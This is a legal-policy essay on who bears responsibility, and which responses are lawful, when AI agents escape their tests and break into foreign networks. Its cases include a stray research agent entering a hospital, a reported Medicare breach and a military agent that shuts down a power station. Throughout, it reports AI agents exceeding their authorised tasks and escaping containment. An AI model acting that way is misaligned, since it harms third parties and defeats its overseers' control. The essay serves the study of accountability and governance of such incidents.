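Investigators can put the same version of the model into the same situation hundreds of times and see how often it tries to break in. This could give them an advantage over crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash with the same crew. To protect the model's weights from copying, it can stay on the developer's machines while B's investigators choose the tests and watch the results. But B's investigators would still learn what the model can do, and A may refuse to show that to a rival.

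Wijk and colleagues relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts. An international team could use a model from another developer and have people check samples of its work.

A small state may have nobody who can lead such an inquiry. Annex 13 lets the lead country delegate all or part of an investigation, and B could likewise delegate to a trusted third country. But Annex 13 applies only to civil aircraft, so AI rules modeled closely on it would leave out military systems, where a wrong guess about intent is most dangerous.

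## Legal responsibility, lawful responses and compensation

An air accident inquiry leaves blame to the courts, and B's inquiry into the hospital break-in could do the same. Lawyers would then start with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. These never became a treaty, but courts and many governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state is responsible only when conduct that counts as its own breaks an obligation it owes under international law, so the damage to B's hospital does not by itself make A responsible.

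### Whose conduct it was

Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official role counts as the state's conduct. These organs include ministries, armed forces, intelligence services and public laboratories. Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an AI agent that A's intelligence service had sent into a telephone company strayed into the hospital, A could not escape responsibility by proving that its orders covered only the telephone company.

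Both articles assume that a person did something. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) writes that the law of state responsibility recognises only human conduct. If an officer formally supervises an AI system but has no real ability to influence it, the result is hard to describe as the officer's act. Boutin therefore looks to the earlier decisions to design and use the system, which people always made. Marques also holds that a state which chooses to deploy such a system takes on responsibility for the foreseeable consequences. A government that itself operated the agent is therefore unlikely to avoid responsibility by arguing that no human chose the hospital.

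International law does not normally attribute a private developer's conduct to the state. Under Article 8, A is responsible for what the company did only if the company acted on A's instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required a high degree of control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a subsidy or a large defence contract would not be enough to make A responsible for what a developer's research agent did.

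The case is less clear if A hires the developer to get into one network in B and the agent goes on to another. Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, the answer depends on whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Passing through the hospital to reach the target would probably count as incidental.

A can also become responsible afterwards under Article 11 if it acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own, as Iran did in 1979 when its leader decided that the militants who had seized the US embassy in Tehran should continue to occupy it. Publicly praising or defending the developer would not normally be enough. But if A's spies learned that the agent was inside the hospital and told the company to leave it there so that they could use its access, A would be responsible from that point.

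The research agent in the original hospital case meets none of these conditions. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, likewise concludes that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state.

### Whether entering a network is unlawful

If A's own laboratory ran the agent, B would still have to identify an obligation that A broke. This would usually be the duty to respect B's sovereignty, but governments disagree about what that duty requires in a computer network. Kurosaki (2026) distinguishes three camps in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

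France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state violates that state's sovereignty, whatever the effects. Most Western governments require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations that international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre, takes the same position. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule here and relies on the ban on coercive intervention. The United States has said only that an operation may break the law "in certain circumstances".

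If the laboratory's agent reads some files at the hospital and leaves, France would consider that a violation of sovereignty, but most Western governments probably would not. If the agent causes the records system to fail, they would agree with France that it was a violation. Britain would ask whether A had coerced B, and an accident is not coercion.

Kurosaki expects custom to move towards the strictest position, because governments will come to treat AI models as national security assets and want legal protection against copying that causes no damage. But the two most prominent holdouts have intelligence services that benefit from the looser rule. Kurosaki is mainly concerned with espionage, but the strict rule would also make any state body's stray AI agent unlawful as soon as it entered a foreign network. B could then demand an explanation without first proving damage.

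### Whether lack of intent is an excuse

The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault. A state that breaks an obligation is responsible even if it did so by accident, unless the obligation itself depends on care or on intent, as it does for genocide. None of the three positions on sovereignty that Kurosaki describes depends on whether the state meant to enter that particular network, although it is hard for a state to coerce another by mistake.

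A might invoke force majeure under Article 23, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. The standard example is a military aircraft that a storm blows into another country's airspace. A state cannot use this defence if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it assumed the risk.

Force majeure is a poor fit for an agent that leaves its task, because A chose to run the agent and decided how much access it would have. After the incidents of 2026, A could also hardly call an escape unforeseen. Marques makes a similar argument about Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed for specific industrial control systems that spread much further. Even if an outsider interfered with the agent, A may not be able to plead force majeure, since methods of manipulating AI systems are well documented. Marques would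 make an exception only for highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation. Where force majeure does apply, Article 27 leaves open whether A must still pay for the damage.

### Mistakes in the use of force

Whether a state took care matters more when it uses force because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so on a strict reading, using force on such a mistaken belief is always a violation. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Japan and several others seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake could excuse an on-the-spot defensive reaction.

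Three scenarios from the legal literature apply this standard to armed underwater drones that fire without asking anyone.

In the first scenario, State A's drones mistake two of State B's warships for attackers and sink them, although the ships are passing lawfully through A's waters. Under the strict reading, A has broken the law. Under the more lenient reading, the answer depends on whether A trained, tested and secured the drones as a reasonable state would, and A should have to prove that it did. A more demanding standard would also require very high reliability, attempts by A's own hackers to subvert the drones, and trials against hostile systems. A would probably not meet that standard, because such thorough testing should have revealed the fault.

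In the second scenario, B secretly corrupts the training data for A's drones, which then attack a third state's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, and a naval operations centre. If B did this before A's final tests, A is probably still responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have exposed the tampering. If B did it afterwards, A has a stronger claim of force majeure, though critics would reply that anyone who deploys such drones should expect sabotage. B may also be responsible if it could foresee the attack. A would need to contact the third state immediately and probably show it the forensic evidence, because that state might otherwise strike back.

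In the third scenario, drones from states A and B clash without any sabotage, each acting as it was trained to. A's drones approach B's and use sonar to study them. B's drones jam the sonar, A's fire warning shots, and B's then sink A's. In 2015, this might have counted as force majeure because such encounters were so rare, but with more of these drones at sea, both states should have foreseen it. For the same reason, force majeure becomes a weaker defence in cases involving AI agents each time another one escapes.

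### When a private developer ran the agent

If A did not control the developer, B can still ask whether A did enough to prevent or stop the harm. The duty of due diligence requires effort, so A does not break it merely because its effort fails.

One source of this duty is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines because it had been watching the channel closely, and nobody could have laid them without its lookouts noticing.

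In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be. A state harmed by an AI system is in a similar position when the logs are in another state. The court did not, however, presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. A coastguard can see mines in a narrow channel, but a government has no comparable view of an AI agent on a company's servers.

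Britain also swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. If B hacked the developer to get the logs, it might likewise violate the sovereignty of the developer's state.

The other standard case involved pollution by a private company. A smelter at Trail in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal awarded compensation, limited the smelter's emissions and made the company install recording instruments. A similar order might require an AI developer to keep agents off the open internet during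 tests and to store logs where the agents cannot alter them.

States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and others say it does. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said that no specific rule has yet formed, and the United States has not accepted one. In 2015 a UN expert group included the idea in its voluntary norms, and both sides cite this. *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" imposes the duty on states that host AI agents. Its version of the duty covers harm from malfunction as well as misuse, and protects foreign companies and individuals as well as governments.

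Even governments that accept the duty have to decide what A must know for it to apply. If B tells A which servers the agent is using, A knows enough to act. A report from the developer is also enough. The case is harder when A has received no warning because it never required developers to report anything. The *Tallinn Manual* covers harm that a state should have known about, but rejects a general duty to monitor networks or prevent harm in advance. On that view, A could remain ignorant without breaking the law, as long as no reasonable government in its position would have known.

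That excuse is becoming less credible for governments with large AI industries. After a series of publicly reported break-ins, a reasonable government would at least ask its developers what their agents had done. It would also need the power to stop an agent, and someone on duty to answer B's call. A country where a foreign company rents a few servers could have a lighter duty, since it may have no engineers who understand the agent and no way to question the developer.

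### The Medicare breach and a military case

No public evidence suggests that the US government instructed or directed OpenAI's agent, so the Medicare breach was private conduct. A claim that the US government failed in its due diligence would also be weak. The public record does not show when it learned of the breach, and in June it had little warning, since the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents became public only in July. The harm was also minor, and the *Tallinn Manual* applies the due diligence duty only to serious adverse consequences.

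The US government would find it harder to excuse a similar breach in 2027, because it now knows that agents escape from tests and its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it could restrict access to a model within hours. The damage could also be far greater, since Medicare manages health data for over 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). But Australia would still be relying on a duty that the US government has not accepted.

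The company's own liability depends on domestic law. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that unauthorised access to restricted data was a relevant federal offence, but that AI agents were "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in law. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required intent or knowledge, for something it had neither ordered nor foreseen. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's note on the Hugging Face attack, finds the same uncertainty about computer misuse offences, although the victim's legal duties are unchanged.

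Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI anyway. He told TimesLIVE, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking" (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). That is true of people who break in on purpose, but Hattie thinks prosecutors could not easily prove intent here. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid this problem because it would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps. Information Age reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties.

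Suppose A's armed forces release an agent to look for weaknesses in B's naval supply network. The agent moves into the control system of a nearby power station and shuts the station down, and patients die when a hospital's backup generators fail. Just Security also warns that the stakes could be much higher when a government loses control of an agent whose task is to attack real targets.

A is responsible for this agent under Articles 4 and 7, even if its orders excluded power stations. In the view of most Western governments, the loss of functionality violates B's sovereignty, and the deaths may make the operation an unlawful use of force. A's lack of intent would matter mainly when B chose its response. A chose to release the agent into a foreign network, so it could not plausibly plead force majeure.

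### What B may do in response

B can protest, expel diplomats or stop buying the developer's products without proving that A broke any rule. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Economic sanctions also count as retorsion, unless B has promised A by treaty not to impose them.

Australia has some leverage of this kind. When news of the breach broke in September, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres that would be among the country's biggest and still needed government clearance. Experts cited by TimesLIVE suggested that planners might give more weight to whether a company benefits the community. Australia could refuse clearance without accusing the United States of anything, though its rules on social media and online news have already angered the Trump administration.

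A countermeasure goes further, because B breaks an obligation of its own to A. For instance, B might suspend landing rights that it owes A's airlines under a treaty until A shuts down the remaining copies of the agent. The 2001 articles set several conditions:

- A must have committed an internationally wrongful act against B.
- B must first call on A to comply, and normally must announce the measure and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, it can protect its rights before giving that notice.
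- B must aim to make A comply, which includes paying for the damage. Punishment is not a permitted purpose.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- B may not use force or violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats.
- B must stop once A has complied.

Britain has said it is not always obliged to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. But notice is especially valuable after an AI incident, because it gives A a last chance to explain.

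The first condition is the main obstacle when a private developer ran the agent, because B would have to show that A failed to exercise due diligence. A state that denies this duty exists cannot make that argument when it is the one harmed. Kurosaki describes a similar problem with sovereignty. If an adversary secretly copied AI training data that Britain shares with its allies, Britain would have no clear violation to respond to under its own legal position.

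B can sometimes plead necessity, even if A has done nothing wrong. Article 25 permits an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of A, and B must not have contributed to the situation. B might plead necessity to disable a server in A from which an agent is shutting down a hospital's intensive care units, if B can't reach anyone in A. Necessity is more useful than a countermeasure in the first hours because B doesn't need to know who ordered the intrusion. However, it covers very few cases. If the hospital can disconnect its network, disabling the server is not the only way to protect patients, and once the intrusion has ended, the peril is no longer imminent.

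Of these responses, only self-defence permits force, and only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice distinguishes an armed attack from lesser uses of force by its scale and effects. Marques notes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also look mainly at consequences when they decide whether a cyber operation counts as force. An agent's copying of patient records would clearly not be an armed attack, but the shutdown of the power station might be, because it caused deaths.

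Legal authorities disagree about whether an unintended act can be an armed attack. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that intent was irrelevant, even if a spying operation caused serious damage that nobody expected. However, when the International Court of Justice rejected a US claim of self-defence in 2003, it considered whether Iran had aimed specifically at American ships. The practical difference may be small, because force in self-defence must also be necessary. If A has reported the accident and stopped the agent, B no longer has an attack to repel. If A is silent and the agent is still active, B has a stronger case for using force, whatever A intended.

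| Response | Must A have broken the law? | Is it available after a private accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, expulsions, most sanctions | No | Yes |
| Countermeasure | Yes | Only if A failed in its due diligence or another duty |
| Necessity | No | Yes, in a grave emergency with no other way out |
| Self-defence | There must be an armed attack | Almost never |

### If B wrongly believes the act was deliberate

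Suppose B concludes that A ordered the hospital break-in and shuts down a government data centre in A as a countermeasure. Three weeks later, the logs show that a private company's agent broke in after straying from a research task, and that A could not have known. B has then acted unlawfully, because A had done nothing unlawful to justify a countermeasure.

B's good faith would probably not protect it. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes a countermeasure on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Although neither government had been involved in the accident, A could demand compensation for B's response and, if B refused, lawfully take countermeasures of its own.

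A mistaken protest or a lawful sanction would not make B a wrongdoer, though it could still damage relations. The law is less settled if B responds with force. Those who accept honest and reasonable mistakes would judge B on what it knew at the time. On that view, B might, oddly, have more legal room for error when it fires a missile than when it switches off a server. B would still have to show that force was necessary, and its mistake would be hard to call reasonable if it had ignored A's offer to open the logs.

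B can protect itself by choosing measures that would be lawful under either explanation. It can disconnect the hospital, block the developer's traffic, demand the records and suspend voluntary cooperation. If it decides on a countermeasure, it should pick one it can reverse within a day.

### Suing the developer

The simplest way for the hospital to recover its losses is to sue the company, because it does not need to prove anything about A's government. In Australia, for example, the law firm Mallesons expects organisations to be liable in many cases for what their AI agents do. But if the company has no assets in B, the hospital would need a court in A to enforce the judgment. The hospital could instead sue in A from the start, but it would have to hire foreign lawyers and follow foreign rules.

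According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), a developer in the United States would probably argue that it did not intend the breach, had taken reasonable precautions and could not have foreseen what the agent did. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents companies that developed or used an AI system from blaming the system. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

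Foreseeability may decide many of these cases. American courts consider it when they ask whether the company owed the victim a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the harm was too remote. Research from LawAI on personal injury by autonomous agents proposes clear rules on duty that favour victims. Courts would still examine the facts in detail when judging carelessness and remoteness, so that developers would not be liable for everything. A hospital that lost money without anyone being injured might face a further obstacle, because American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial loss.

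The hospital may not need to understand the model to prove carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances alone. Lior would also hold companies that host or deploy a model partly liable if their choices contributed to the harm. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Evidence from American investigations could later help foreign victims too.

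### A claim between governments

B can also claim against A. If A was responsible for a wrongful act, it owes full reparation, which may include restoring what it damaged, paying compensation and apologising. Boutin stresses that a responsible state must also stop the conduct and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not repeat it. After an AI incident, this guarantee may matter more to B than compensation, because the same model may still be running.

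When the victim is a private hospital, it must normally try A's courts before B can take up its claim. B can act immediately if the harm was to B itself, as with the Medicare portal. In either case, there is probably no international court that can hear B's claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Most claims will therefore end in negotiation, perhaps with a payment that doesn't admit liability. Australia is not publicly known to have sought compensation from the US government or OpenAI.

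Even a court would not order A to pay for a private accident if A had taken reasonable care. The hospital would then bear its own losses unless the developer paid.

### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

Space law avoids this result. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to show that anyone broke a rule or was careless. This liability also covers private launches. A victim can bring a claim through its government without first going to court. The launching state can reduce or avoid liability if the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. If talks do not settle the claim within a year, either side can ask for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed.

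Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet surveillance satellite, broke up over its northern territories on January 24, 1978. Radioactive debris fell across a vast, thinly populated area. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. It claimed just over C$6 million of this in January 1979, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability.

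Canada did not have to prove why the satellite had failed, and nobody doubted who owned it. Even so, Canada waited more than three years for compensation and recovered less than a quarter of its costs. One legal difficulty was that the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, while Canada had mostly paid to find and remove debris. A hospital or government agency would face a similar problem if an AI system broke into its network but did no harm there, because most of its expenses would be for investigators and rebuilding systems. A convention for AI would have to cover those costs expressly.

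### Should the same rule apply to AI?

The strongest argument for absolute liability is that B would struggle to prove carelessness. The logs are in A, and the developer may not understand why its agent acted as it did, so B could spend years trying. Under absolute liability, B would need to show only that the agent came from A and caused the damage. A's government would also have a financial reason to supervise its developers, and less to gain from disguising an attack as an accident.

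The comparison with space is limited because launches are rare and hard to hide, and each one has an identifiable launching state. A Chinese customer might run an AI agent using an American company's model on servers in Singapore, and all three countries could deny that the agent was theirs. The space convention makes states that launch together jointly liable, but those states know in advance that they are taking part in a launch. For models that anyone can download, absolute liability could make a government pay for damage caused by an agent that no one on its territory had run.

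Such a rule also raises objections of fairness, since taxpayers would be insuring some of the world's most valuable companies. Victims might spend less on security, even with an exception for gross negligence, and governments would argue over whether leaving a server unpatched counted. The rule would achieve little without the United States and China, which have the most to lose from it.

Nuclear law offers a compromise. Under treaties that date from the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable regardless of fault, usually up to a fixed limit, and must carry insurance. Its government makes up the difference if the insurance falls short of that limit. An AI treaty could begin with agents that developers run themselves, as in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, where nobody disputes whose agent it was. It would cover physical harm, loss of service and the reasonable cost of investigation.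 The nuclear treaties generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI treaty should instead name the country where the harm occurred, because otherwise the hospital would have to sue in A.
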